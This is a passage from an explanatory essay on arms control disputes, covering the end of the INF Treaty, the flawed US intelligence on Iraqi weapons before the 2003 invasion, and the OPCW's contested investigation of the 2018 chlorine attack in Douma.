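The violation made it much easier for the United States to leave the treaty. The European Union and Germany had criticised Trump's announcement in October, but within weeks NATO endorsed the American finding, and by February it held Russia solely responsible for the treaty's end. The allies would probably not have done that if the United States had complained only about China.

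The two explanations are connected, because Russia too was worried about countries outside the treaty. In 2007 its defence minister told his American counterpart, Robert Gates, that Russia wanted to withdraw to counter Iran, Pakistan and China. That year Russia, with American support, asked other countries to accept the treaty's ban, and none did. Anderson and Nelson (2019), in *The INF Treaty*, argue that Russia turned to secret violation after this effort failed. They call the violation the catalyst of the crisis, but think both governments had already begun to doubt a treaty that bound only them. Coats, however, believed that Russia had designed the missile to threaten Europe, and that it cheated instead of withdrawing so that the United States would remain bound.

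The most reasonable conclusion is that the violation gave the United States grounds for leaving and the support of its allies, and that the Trump administration used those grounds because it disliked the treaty and was concerned about China. It is uncertain whether the treaty could have survived if Russia had destroyed the missiles, which it never did. Bolton had suggested that China would have to give up its missiles as well, but in December 2018 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo gave Russia sixty days to return to compliance and did not ask for anything from China.

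## Iraq's missing weapons and the 2003 invasion

On 19 March 2003 a coalition led by the United States went to war with Iraq, mainly on the false charge that Saddam Hussein's government was hiding chemical and biological weapons and rebuilding its nuclear programme. When the United States accused Russia over the 9M729, it had no inspectors in Russia. In Iraq, United Nations inspectors had been working for almost four months with the right to enter any site, and they had found none of the alleged weapons. But the Security Council required Iraq to prove that the weapons were gone, rather than asking the inspectors to prove that Iraq was guilty.

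### A duty to prove the weapons were gone

After Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council made the lifting of economic sanctions depend on disarmament. Iraq had to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and any missile with a range above 150 km. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handled the nuclear inspections, and a new body, UNSCOM, handled the rest.

Iraq at first declared only some of its chemical weapons and missiles, and none of its biological or nuclear work. The inspections proved more intrusive than Saddam had expected, so in July 1991 he ordered his son-in-law Hussein Kamil to destroy many of the undeclared weapons in secret. This account comes from *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of the report by the Robb-Silberman commission (2005), which President Bush had ordered to investigate American intelligence. No inspectors watched the destruction and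 Iraq failed to document it, so it lost its best means of proving that it had disarmed.

In 1995 inspectors confronted Iraq with evidence that it had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its civilian laboratories could use. After Kamil defected that August, Iraq admitted that it had produced 30,165 litres of biological agents before the Gulf War and loaded some of them into bombs and missile warheads. The admission showed that Iraq had lied for four years, which made outsiders less willing to believe its claim that nothing was left. American agencies were already wary because they had discovered in 1991 that they had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme.

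Iraq stopped cooperating with inspectors in 1998. UNSCOM withdrew them before American and British air strikes that December, and they never returned, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The Security Council created a successor, UNMOVIC, a year later, but its inspectors entered Iraq only after Resolution 1441 of November 2002 offered the country a "final opportunity" to comply. On 7 December Iraq submitted a 12,000-page declaration that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq*, largely repeated earlier ones.

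Iraq had to hand over the missing items or provide evidence that they no longer existed, as UNMOVIC's head explained in Blix (2003), *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council*. For example, Iraq said that in 1991 it had destroyed 157 bombs built to carry biological agents. UNSCOM had dug up 24 of them. In early 2003 Iraqi crews excavated the same site while UNMOVIC watched, and they accounted for another 104, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. Liquid from two of the bombs tested positive for anthrax. Iraq had evidently told the truth about most of the bombs, but 29 were still missing, and Iraq could not show that it had not kept them unless more digging turned them up.

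### The aluminium tubes

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies issued a joint assessment called a National Intelligence Estimate. Most of them judged with "moderate confidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade. Their main evidence was a set of aluminium tubes.

In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes 81 mm across, made of a strong alloy called 7075-T6, and they obtained samples from a shipment seized abroad. The CIA believed that Iraq wanted them as rotors for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed. It argued that the alloy, price, dimensions and narrow manufacturing tolerances went far beyond what a rocket required. The dimensions also resembled those of two early centrifuge designs, one of which Iraq had worked on before 1991.

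The Energy Department, which had the government's leading nuclear experts, thought the tubes were more likely to be bodies for Iraq's 81 mm artillery rocket. They had the same alloy, diameter and wall thickness as the rocket tubes Iraq had declared to the IAEA in 1996. They were too narrow and thick-walled to make good centrifuge rotors. Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that centrifuges made from them could enrich uranium, but badly. A centrifuge Iraq had built with German help before the Gulf War could do four to five times as much enrichment work. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges made from the tubes to produce one bomb a year. It was trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000, and no country secretly pursuing a bomb had ever run that many.

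The price was unremarkable too. Iraq paid up to $17.50 a tube, and an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for tubes with looser tolerances. The tolerances were a better argument for the CIA, because they seemed excessive for a rocket. But using the tubes as rotors would have required substantial modifications that made the precision pointless. The Energy Department added that inexperienced engineers often set needlessly strict specifications when they copy a foreign weapon.

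After the invasion, Iraqis told the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for the weapons, that they had tightened the specifications to make the rockets more accurate. The group remained puzzled that Iraq was also accepting lower-quality local tubes for the same rockets. It attributed the inconsistency to bureaucratic inefficiency and engineers' fear of their superiors.

The Energy Department's objections failed partly because the CIA relied on other experts. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, which specialised in conventional weapons, called it "highly unlikely" that the tubes were for rockets. Its two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket, although the Energy Department had published them in August 2001. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested finding the specifications of the Italian Medusa, the rocket that Iraq had copied.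 The agency refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

The Energy Department also weakened its own dissent by agreeing that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It based that judgement on thinner evidence, including reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. One of its analysts told the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say otherwise. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau rejected both the centrifuge theory and the wider conclusion. Every agency had an equal vote in the estimate, so readers saw that "most agencies" agreed, even though the Energy Department, which knew most about centrifuges, disagreed about the main evidence.

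### Curveball

The agencies were surer about biological weapons. They had "high confidence" that Iraq possessed them, largely because they believed it was making them in mobile laboratories. Nearly all the information about these laboratories came from an Iraqi chemical engineer who had received asylum in Germany and whom American officials code-named Curveball.

German intelligence questioned him but would not let the Americans do so. The US Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001 without trying to check his background, because its collectors regarded themselves as a "conduit" and left validation to the analysts. The analysts could judge whether the laboratories he described would work, but they could not tell whether he had ever seen one.

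There were several warnings about him. Satellite images from 2001 showed a wall across the route his trucks supposedly used, but analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary structure to fool the satellites. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, although it was inclined to believe much of what he reported. That autumn, a representative of the service handling him told a CIA division chief over lunch that the source might be inventing his story, and that the service would deny this if asked.

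On 19 December 2002 CIA officials met to decide how far to trust Curveball. An officer from the division that dealt with the German intelligence service argued that nobody had vetted him and that he had become less helpful once he no longer needed help to resettle. The agency's biological weapons analyst replied that his reports were detailed, technically accurate and corroborated. The official who had called the meeting deferred to the analyst as the person who knew the case best. But the officer argued, with good reason, that the supporting evidence showed only that Curveball had visited certain places.

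The doubts became milder as they passed up the chain of command. The division chief said he had warned both George Tenet, the CIA director, and Tenet's deputy before Secretary of State Colin Powell addressed the Security Council on 5 February 2003. Both men denied being warned, and the commission did not settle who was right. It found no evidence that anyone told Powell about the doubts, and he described the mobile laboratories in his speech.

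The estimate attributed this information to multiple sources, but the three besides Curveball had supplied only one report each. The Defense Intelligence Agency had declared one of the three a fabricator in May 2002 but failed to withdraw his report, and analysts kept using it. After the invasion, investigators learned that Curveball had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the programme began, and had been abroad during a fatal accident in 1998 that he claimed to have witnessed. The CIA withdrew his reports in May 2004.

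His story also affected other judgements. Some chemical weapons analysts had begun to think Iraq had little left, but they changed their minds because they reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. Foreign intelligence services also exchanged reports without naming their sources, so several services could appear to confirm a claim that came from one person.

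### The Niger documents

Most of the agencies gave the third strand little weight, but it mattered more to the public case for war. In late 2001 and early 2002 a foreign intelligence service told the CIA that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq 500 tons of yellowcake, a semi-processed uranium ore. The CIA sent a former ambassador, Joseph Wilson, to ask about it. Both believers and sceptics could find support in what a former prime minister of Niger told him. The former prime minister said he knew of no such contract, but he recalled meeting an Iraqi delegation in 1999 to discuss "expanding commercial relations", which he had taken to mean uranium.

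In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome documents that appeared to record a sale of uranium to Iraq. The State Department's intelligence bureau soon expressed serious doubts that they were genuine. CIA analysts did not obtain copies for several months, and meanwhile they answered policymakers' questions without mentioning those doubts. On 28 January 2003 Bush told Congress that the British government had learned of recent Iraqi attempts to buy uranium in Africa.

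The IAEA's team leader needed only hours to show that the documents were crude forgeries, according to SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors* by Robert Kelley, one of the agency's inspectors. They contained misspelled words, forged signatures and wrong titles for officials. One document dated a meeting Wednesday, 7 July 2000, but that day was a Friday. As with the yellow rain samples, American officials could have made an easy and decisive check themselves long before somebody else did.

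### What the inspectors found

Between 27 November 2002 and 17 March 2003, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which UN inspectors had never visited. The IAEA carried out 237 at 148 sites, 27 of them new. UNMOVIC (2003) reported that its teams gave no notice, nearly always got in promptly, and saw no convincing evidence that the Iraqis knew they were coming.

The inspectors did find violations. Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile exceeded the permitted range, and Iraq had begun destroying its stock under supervision when the war started. The inspectors also found 231 illegal missile engines, 14 empty rocket warheads that could carry chemical weapons, and a small bottle's worth of a mustard gas ingredient. They found no stockpile and no sign of recent production.

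The nuclear findings were close to conclusive. IAEA inspectors examined the Iraqi rocket programme's purchasing records, factories and stores, and concluded that the tubes were for rockets. On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's head, told the Security Council that the agency had "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear programme, the Arms Control Association reported.

Blix could not go as far. Jars of anthrax are easier to hide than a uranium enrichment plant, and the long list of items that Iraq could not account for was no shorter. He said that nobody should conclude an item existed merely because it was unaccounted for, but he did not rule out hidden weapons. Iraq had named people who had helped destroy its anthrax, but UNMOVIC had to leave before it could interview them. Blix had told the Council that the remaining work would take months.

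Six days before the war, the Congressional Research Service (2003) suggested that judgements of Iraq's compliance might depend less on evidence than on assumptions about whether inspections could work. Several more months of searches that found nothing would not have settled the question of compliance for anyone convinced that Iraq could outwit the inspectors.

### What was there, and why Saddam stayed ambiguous

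According to the Acronym Institute, David Kay, the first head of the Iraq Survey Group, reported in October 2003 that the group had found remnants of old programmes, including clandestine laboratories, but no weapons. His successor, Charles Duelfer, published the full findings a year later.

| Subject | American estimate, October 2002 | Iraq Survey Group, 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Iraq was rebuilding its programme | The programme ended in 1991 and Iraq's ability to revive it decayed |
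| Biological | Iraq had weapons and mobile production plants | Iraq destroyed its weapons in 1991 and 1992; no evidence of mobile plants |
| Chemical | Probably 100 to 500 tonnes, much of it new | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991; only old munitions remained |
| Missiles | Iraq had missiles that exceeded the UN limit | Correct |

*Regime Strategic Intent*, the opening part of Duelfer's report, concludes that Saddam wanted to restore Iraq's WMD capability once sanctions had ended. There was no written plan, so this finding relied heavily on interviews with captured officials who feared prosecution and sometimes misled their questioners.

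The same interviews suggest why Saddam did not do more to prove that Iraq had disarmed. He believed that chemical weapons had stopped Iranian offensives in the 1980s and that his arsenal had deterred American forces from marching on Baghdad in 1991. He considered Iran the greater danger and told his interrogator that he feared an Iranian land attack more than American air strikes. Full cooperation might end the sanctions, but it would also show Iran that Iraq had nothing left. Saddam therefore tried to cooperate enough to weaken support for sanctions without removing all doubt.

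Saddam also kept his own side in doubt. Only a handful of people knew that Iraq had destroyed the weapons in 1991. His generals were surprised when he told them in December 2002 that Iraq had none, and some apparently still expected chemical weapons to appear when the Americans attacked.

Calling all this a bluff would be an exaggeration. Iraq repeatedly and publicly denied having banned weapons, and it obstructed inspectors partly because Saddam resented foreign intrusion and feared losing face. He had also learned from the events of 1995 that admitting more could bring tougher inspections instead of relief.

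### When finding nothing is evidence

American analysts often treated a lack of evidence as a sign of successful concealment. One CIA memorandum stated that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM" indicated that the mobile laboratories were well hidden. Analysts dismissed Iraq's explanation that the tubes were for rockets as a cover story. The agencies judged that Iraq readmitted inspectors in 2002 partly because Saddam was confident of hiding his weapons. Duelfer later called the same decision a "key indicator" that Iraq had no large stockpiles (PBS, 2004).

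Finding no weapons can never make it more probable that they exist. Inspectors are certain to find nothing if there are no weapons, but if there are weapons, they are certain to find nothing only if the weapons are perfectly hidden. The more likely the inspectors were to miss everything, the less an empty search lowers the probability that weapons exist.

Suppose, for illustration, that a government is 90% sure a country has hidden weapons, and inspectors find none. Its confidence should fall only to 86% if inspectors would miss such weapons 70% of the time, to 73% if they would miss them 30% of the time, and to 31% if they would miss them 5% of the time. Nuclear programmes are closest to the last case because they need large plants and rare materials, while a few litres of anthrax are closer to the first. This supports both Blix's caution about biological weapons and ElBaradei's confidence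 about nuclear ones.

Missing evidence can count against a suspect when an innocent party would have produced it. If a government that keeps careful records can't produce any for the destruction of a whole arsenal, suspicion is reasonable. In Iraq this inference was weaker than it looked, because Saddam's orders on sensitive matters were rarely written down and he had wanted to keep these weapons secret. Signs of active concealment, such as trucks leaving a site just before inspectors arrive, are also real evidence, unlike concealment that an analyst merely assumes to explain an empty building.

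The rule that Iraq had to prove its disarmament may have encouraged this mistake. It made sense for deciding whether to lift sanctions, since it kept Iraq from benefiting by withholding information. But a country can fail to account for weapons it no longer has. The Robb-Silberman commission criticised analysts for applying the same burden of proof in their own work. The CIA's nuclear analysts said that only specific information from a very well-placed source could have persuaded them that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme.

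### Explaining the failure

The commission blamed poor collection and poor analysis. It accepted that Iraq's history made it reasonable to suspect hidden weapons, but found that the agencies had come to presume they existed. In twelve years the agencies had not produced a single paper on whether Saddam might have destroyed his weapons. They also presented their conclusions with too much certainty. They admitted only on page 13 of the estimate that they knew less about Iraq's nuclear programme than they had before the Gulf War.

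The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed any analyst's judgement. But it reported that analysts expected war and that some felt challenging the consensus would be unwelcome. After the invasion, two analysts who pressed the CIA to correct its assessments had to leave their unit. The commission's mandate did not cover how policymakers had used the intelligence, so its finding does not show whether they exaggerated it.

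The Senate Intelligence Committee took up that question in a June 2008 report. It found that intelligence generally supported officials' public statements about Iraqi weapons, but that officials had failed to convey how much the agencies disagreed about the nuclear programme. Intelligence did not support their suggestions that Iraq and al-Qaeda were partners. *Tortured Truths* (Cirincione, 2005) describes one case in which disagreement about the nuclear programme was left out. In September 2002 Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said that the tubes were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs", although her staff had heard months earlier that the Energy Department's experts thought the tubes were probably for rockets.

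The political scientist Robert Jervis, in his book *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), defended part of the agencies' reasoning. He argued that active weapons programmes were the most plausible explanation of Saddam's behaviour and that better analysis would probably have led to the same conclusion, held with much less confidence. He thought the inquiries were wrong to assume that sound methods would have produced the right answer. The arithmetic above is on his side, since someone who starts out nearly certain can reason correctly about an empty search and still believe in the weapons. Lower confidence would have mattered all the same, because it would have strengthened the case for letting the inspectors continue. (Memories of this failure also influenced American advice about a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007.)

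Jervis's defence is more convincing for October 2002 than for March 2003. By then inspectors had visited hundreds of sites, some on American tips, and the agencies had good reason to reconsider. Instead, in February the CIA listed 21 biological agents that it thought Iraq could use. Kelley recalls complaining that the inspectors' findings were not reaching Washington. He says a contact at the US mission in Vienna advised him to give up because "they don't want to hear what you have to say".

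That remark is one man's recollection, but it raises doubt about whether better intelligence would have prevented the war. The United States failed to win the Security Council's backing and invaded anyway. The invasion ended an inspection system that, together with sanctions, had already led Iraq to give up the weapons the invaders were looking for.

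## The chemical attacks in Syria and the disputed findings on Douma

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that bans making, keeping or using chemical weapons. Its inspectors work for all 193 member states, so an international body could judge the evidence when other countries accused Syria of breaking the treaty. Syria and Russia still rejected the OPCW's main findings, and two of its former inspectors disputed its account of an attack on the town of Douma.

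On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin, a nerve agent, killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. The United States prepared to bomb Syria, but then agreed with Russia that Syria would join the convention and give up its chemical weapons. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and by mid-2014 ships had taken the last of them abroad for destruction. OPCW experts kept finding gaps in the declaration and never accepted it as complete.

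Chlorine was a separate problem because any state may keep it, and industry produces about 65 million tonnes a year. Under the convention, it becomes a chemical weapon only when someone uses it or intends to use it to poison people, so possessing it does not prove a violation.

### Who could assign blame

The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission, set up in 2014, could determine only whether somebody had used a toxic chemical as a weapon. In 2015 the Security Council created a Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the OPCW and the United Nations, to identify those responsible. It blamed the Syrian government for several chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group for mustard gas attacks.

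The most important case for the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism was Khan Shaykhun, a northern town where sarin killed more than 80 people on 4 April 2017. The United States fired cruise missiles at a Syrian air base three days later. In October the mechanism held the Syrian government responsible, partly because the sarin's chemistry matched an ingredient from Syria's old stockpile. Russia objected that the investigators had never visited the town. It vetoed the mechanism's renewal three times that October and November, and the mechanism closed.

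Reports of chemical attacks increased early in 2018, when nobody had the authority to assign blame. Analysts thought the two might be connected, according to the OPCW's later report on Douma (2023), but the Syrian army also began a major offensive in those months.

In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to have its own staff identify the attackers in Syria. The new Investigation and Identification Team began work a year later. It establishes facts and leaves formal judgements of non-compliance to the member states. Russia said the vote exceeded the organisation's powers and gave the team no evidence. (Any member could also have demanded a challenge inspection, which a later section describes.)

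### The attack and the air strikes

By April 2018 Douma was the last rebel-held town in eastern Ghouta. Surrender talks with Jaysh al-Islam, the armed group that controlled it, broke down on 6 April, and heavy bombing resumed. The next evening residents reported gas at two apartment buildings. At one, which the OPCW calls Location 2, a yellow industrial cylinder lay with its nose in a hole in a rooftop terrace, and dozens of people were dead inside the building. At the other, Location 4, a similar cylinder lay on a bed on the top floor, and the building was empty.

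Jaysh al-Islam negotiated its surrender the following morning. Insiders told investigators that the gas attack had played a key role in the decision. Their account weakens Syria and Russia's argument that a chemical attack would have been futile.

Russian officers visited Location 2 on 9 April, and the Russian defence ministry said its representatives had found no evidence of chemical weapons. Early on 14 April the United States, Britain and France bombed a research centre near Damascus and a military site near Homs in response to the attack. OPCW inspectors did not reach Location 2 until 21 April or Location 4 until 25 April. Russian military police were guarding both sites by then. Somebody had rotated the cylinder on the roof and removed most of the metal frame beside it.

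The three governments had therefore punished Syria before any international inspector had taken a sample. Their accusation now looks correct, but at the time no independent finding supported it. The strikes also gave critics reason to suspect that the OPCW would come under pressure to agree with three of its most powerful members.

### The 2019 finding and its critics

On 1 March 2019 the Fact-Finding Mission reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that a toxic chemical had been used as a weapon in Douma. The chemical was "likely molecular chlorine", or chlorine gas, and the two cylinders were a possible source. The mission did not assign blame because it had no mandate to, as DW's *OPCW confirms chemical attack in Syria* (2019) explained.

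"Reasonable grounds" is the usual standard for international commissions of inquiry. It requires a sufficient and reliable body of information, but much less certainty than a criminal conviction. The UN team that investigated Ghouta in 2013 had used stronger language, reporting "clear and convincing evidence" of sarin.

In May 2019 a group of British academics published a leaked paper by Ian Henderson, an OPCW engineer, who thought it more likely that somebody had placed both cylinders by hand. The official report did not mention his work. According to Al-Bab (2019), a blog on the Middle East, the group presented the paper as evidence that France, Britain and the United States had "hijacked" the OPCW.

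A second former inspector, who used the name Alex, said that managers had rewritten an early draft to make the evidence look stronger. In an email that WikiLeaks published that November, he complained that the new text was misleading about the amounts of chlorine compounds, which were only traces in some samples. WikiLeaks also released minutes of a June 2018 meeting at which toxicologists told OPCW staff that the victims' symptoms did not fit chlorine exposure. Al-Bab (2019) reviewed the first six leaked documents and considered such disagreement normal and healthy in an investigation.

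Outside critics focused on method. *Briefing note on the Final Report of the OPCW Fact-Finding Mission* objected that the mission had considered no explanation except a chemical attack and had merged all the witness testimony into one account without analysing the discrepancies. An open letter published by the Courage Foundation called for more transparency. Its signatories included the OPCW's first Director-General and several former inspectors.

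The OPCW's first replies dealt mostly with procedure. Its Director-General, Fernando Arias, said in the OPCW's *Remarks of the Director-General at the Briefing for States Parties* (2019) that Henderson's leaked paper pointed towards attribution, which was outside the Fact-Finding Mission's mandate, so he had directed it to the new identification team. This explanation was only partly convincing. The mission had itself commissioned three studies of the impact damage, and a finding that somebody had planted the cylinders would have affected its conclusion that a chemical attack had taken place.

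The leak inquiry did not settle the matter either, because its *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) concerned how documents had become public, not whether their arguments were sound. iNFOnews reported that Arias stood by the 2019 conclusions when he presented the report. The three impact studies remained unpublished, so outsiders could not check them against Henderson's paper.

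In January 2023, the identification team published its own, fuller report on Douma. The team had obtained 66 witness statements, data on 70 samples and advice from ten outside specialists, and it had tested the theory that somebody staged the attack.

### Traces of chlorine

Chlorine gas reacts with its surroundings and disappears within hours, so inspectors arriving two weeks later could not expect to detect it. They looked instead for compounds it leaves behind in wood, concrete, paint and fabric. The mission took 44 samples at Location 2 and 20 at Location 4, and sent some to two OPCW-approved laboratories.

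One set of compounds forms when chlorine atoms attach to phenols, a family of chemicals present in many materials. Household bleach can attach up to three chlorine atoms, but each one makes the next harder to add, and the team's chemist found no scientific record of bleach adding a fourth. Tetrachlorophenol, which has four chlorine atoms, was present at both buildings. This suggested that the source was concentrated chlorine gas.

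Some wood preservatives also contain tetrachlorophenol, but only as a minor impurity in pentachlorophenol. The laboratories did not find pentachlorophenol in the samples, so a preservative was an unlikely source.

The team also responded indirectly to the complaint about trace amounts, by comparing samples instead of relying on absolute quantities. A laboratory exposed pieces of the wood to chlorine again to see how much unreacted material was left. Trichlorophenol, one of the chlorine compounds, increased only fivefold in the pieces that were already most heavily exposed, which came from floor level, but a hundredfold in the least exposed, which came from about two metres up. Chlorine is 2.5 times as heavy as air, so it should leave this pattern. Anyone faking the evidence with bleach would have had to reproduce the pattern without knowing where the inspectors would take samples.

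Some of this evidence is less independent because the inspectors did not collect it. At Location 2, where people died, the tetrachlorophenol came from a piece of concrete that a third party had collected on 8 April and that a laboratory first received on 24 July. The team said it had reconstructed the chain of custody, the record of who held the sample at each stage. At Location 4, the same compound was found in a pillow cover and paint that the inspectors had collected themselves.

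Another marker was a pair of compounds, bornyl chloride and trichlorophenol, found in pine or similar wood from both buildings. The team's chemist said that only chlorine would produce both on its own. Scientists learned of this marker through the Douma investigation, so a forger could hardly have known to fake it. For the same reason, researchers had not tested it elsewhere before the OPCW relied on it.

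By May 2019 Russia no longer contested that the cylinders might have contained chlorine. The main dispute was over how they had reached the buildings.

### How the victims died

The toxicologists' 2018 objection was serious. Chlorine irritates the eyes and throat immediately, so people normally try to escape it, and fluid in the lungs can take hours to build up. But videos from Location 2 showed bodies close together, with foam at the nose and mouth.

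The identification team gave anonymised accounts from 55 people to an independent toxicologist, who concluded that they were consistent with a rapid release of a very large dose. At 25 to 50 parts per million, fluid collects in the lungs over three or four hours, but above 400, people die within minutes. The team estimated that the concentration at Location 2 reached at least 1,000 parts per million.

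According to two separately built computer models, the gas could have blocked escape from the third-floor flats after about 20 seconds and from the second floor after 60, and reached a lethal concentration on every floor within three minutes. Many residents had been sheltering in the basement from the bombing. Local advice was to climb higher during a chemical attack, so some of them probably went up the stairs towards the cylinder. Rescuers found most of the bodies on the first and second floors and on the stairs.

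This explains why so many people failed to escape. However, the models rest on the assumption that the cylinder released its chlorine on the roof, so they show only that the chlorine could have killed people this quickly. The team acknowledged that none of the symptoms was unique to chlorine. It attributed the victims' contorted limbs to seizures caused by lack of oxygen, but barely explained their constricted pupils, a typical sign of nerve agents. Laboratories found no nerve agent in the samples. The team's toxicology section did not discuss the 2018 meeting.

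Post-mortem examinations might have helped, but nobody carried them out for the OPCW. In its replies to Syria, the OPCW (2019) said it had considered exhuming the bodies and had told Syria so in April 2018. Syria answered on 4 May with a list of conditions, and the OPCW dropped the idea because so much time had passed.

### Dropped or placed?

Henderson's strongest argument was about the damage to the roofs. In his model of Location 2, a falling cylinder would have gone straight through the concrete, but the real one had stopped in the hole. He concluded that somebody had probably put it in an existing crater.

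His model assumed that the cylinder had fallen from at least 500 metres. This assumption matters because it affects the impact speed. Without air resistance, an object falling from height *h* lands at a speed of √(2*gh*), where *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared.

| Height of the drop | Speed without air resistance | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| 16 m | 18 m/s | Roughly the drop from the tallest neighbouring building at Location 4 |
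| 140 m | 52 m/s | The team's minimum for Location 4 |
| 175 m | 59 m/s | Fits Location 2 if the cylinder hit the terrace directly |
| 500 m | 99 m/s | Henderson's minimum for Location 2 |
| 1,000 m | 140 m/s | Too high for Location 4, where the bedroom floor stayed intact |

Air resistance reduces these speeds somewhat. The team's experts estimated that the crater at Location 2 required an impact at about 55 metres per second, little more than half the speed of a fall from 500 metres. They pointed out that Henderson had given no reason for his minimum height. His result excluded only a high drop, so the team's answer on this point was convincing.

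He also argued that the cylinder at Location 4 could not have passed through the hole in the roof with its valve intact. The experts estimated that the cylinder and its frame were 167.5 cm long before impact, and the hole was 166 cm long. But the impact had bent the fins and torn the rear of the frame, shortening the cylinder and frame to about 150 cm. This answer is also reasonable, although it relies on estimates because nobody knew the frame's exact shape before it hit the roof.

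The answer to Henderson's third objection is weaker. The bed was not under the hole, and the cylinder pointed the opposite way from its direction at impact. The experts suggested that the cylinder had bounced off the floor and turned over. They called this plausible and noted that any other resting place in the room would have been just as unlikely, but their explanation shows only that such a bounce was possible.

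The flight simulations have a similar limitation, because a model this sensitive to small changes can fit many kinds of damage. One expert calculated almost 80,000 trajectories and found that a cylinder dropped from the same low height could land flat, as at Location 4, or nose first, as at Location 2. In one example, tilting the cylinder four more degrees at release changed how it landed. The calculations removed an apparent contradiction between the two scenes.

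Physical evidence is a better reason to reject manual placement. Steel bars in the terrace at Location 2 were bent inwards, and marks on the cylinder matched a metal mesh that it seemed to have struck at speed. Each full cylinder and its frame weighed almost 300 kg. Anyone staging an attack would have had to carry one up several flights of stairs in each building during heavy shelling, without anyone reporting it. They could not have dropped the cylinders from a neighbouring building either, because Location 2 had no taller neighbour and test cylinders dropped 16 metres did not break through a replica of the roof at Location 4.

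### Whose helicopter?

Both cylinders had too little forward speed to have been dropped from an aeroplane. Their frames had wheels for rolling them inside a cargo bay and fins for steadying them as they fell. Investigators had found similar frames and cylinders after chlorine attacks at Kafr Zeita in 2016, Ltamenah in 2017 and Saraqib two months before Douma.

Fourteen witnesses placed the attack between 19:10 and 19:40. Flight records showed no helicopters over Douma from 17:40 to 19:04. Five Mi-8/17 transport helicopters left Dumayr air base between 19:00 and 19:23. The base is 32 km from Douma, about eight minutes away at full speed. Observers saw five helicopters circling over the town between 19:10 and 19:38.

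Only the Syrian and Russian air forces controlled the airspace, and both flew this type of helicopter. The team attributed the attack to Syria because it had already linked Syrian helicopters to similar cylinders, and because the Syrian air force had assigned seven of these helicopters to the Tiger Forces, an elite army unit operating from Dumayr. It also said it had no conclusive information that any other air force had flown such helicopters over Douma. The evidence that a helicopter dropped the cylinders is therefore stronger than the evidence that the helicopter was Syrian.

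Russia objected that the team's calculations required a height of less than 1,000 metres, while Syrian helicopters did not fly below 2,000 metres over towns because of the risk of ground fire. The team replied that the attack took place after sunset and that military analysts and pilots considered a low flight technically possible. This shows that a crew could have flown that low, but the team offered less evidence about why it would have taken the risk.

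### Russia's staging claim

Syria and Russia said that armed groups and the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue organisation, had staged the attack with Western help. Russia presented alleged witnesses from Douma at a news conference. Al-Bab's *Denying the Obvious* criticised this for disregarding witness protection. The identification team asked both governments for evidence. Syria did not reply, and Russia repeated that the team had no valid mandate.

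The team considered whether the victims could have been killed elsewhere and their bodies brought in. Witnesses and medical staff had reported no wounds from blows or shrapnel, and videos showed none. Because the bodies were already rigid when rescuers carried them out early on 8 April, the team inferred that the victims had been dead for no more than about 9 to 16 hours. This ruled out corpses from earlier battles but not deaths elsewhere that day.

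The team found no photograph, intercept or satellite image of anyone staging the scene. This is fairly weak evidence against staging, because conspirators would have hidden their work and Syria never let the team visit the sites. The evidence of gas spreading through the buildings and of heavy impacts on the roofs is a much better reason to reject the claim.

Syria also lost the most important physical evidence, the cylinders. It had taken them away in 2018, promising to investigate who had used them. In July 2021 it told the OPCW that an air strike had destroyed them a month earlier. It never shared the results of its investigation.

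A chlorine attack from a Syrian helicopter accounts for the evidence much better than staging does, although the cylinder's bounce onto the bed and some of the symptoms remain poorly explained. The OPCW would have had a stronger case with the public if it had answered Henderson in detail in 2019 instead of waiting almost four years.

### Suspension, and what Assad had kept

The OPCW had penalised Syria before it published its findings on Douma. The identification team's first two reports blamed the Syrian air force for attacks at Ltamenah and Saraqib, and Syria missed a 90-day deadline to declare its remaining chemical weapons. On 21 April 2021 the OPCW's members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organisation. They had never done this to any country before. *OPCW Confirms More Syrian Chemical Weapons Use* (Rozei, 2023) noted that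 Douma became the fifth attack the team attributed to Syria.

Syria remained a member of the convention, which survived both the violations and the dispute over them. The suspension did not bring Bashar al-Assad's government into compliance, but it left Syria obliged to disarm, so inspectors still had a legal basis for returning when rebels overthrew him in December 2024.

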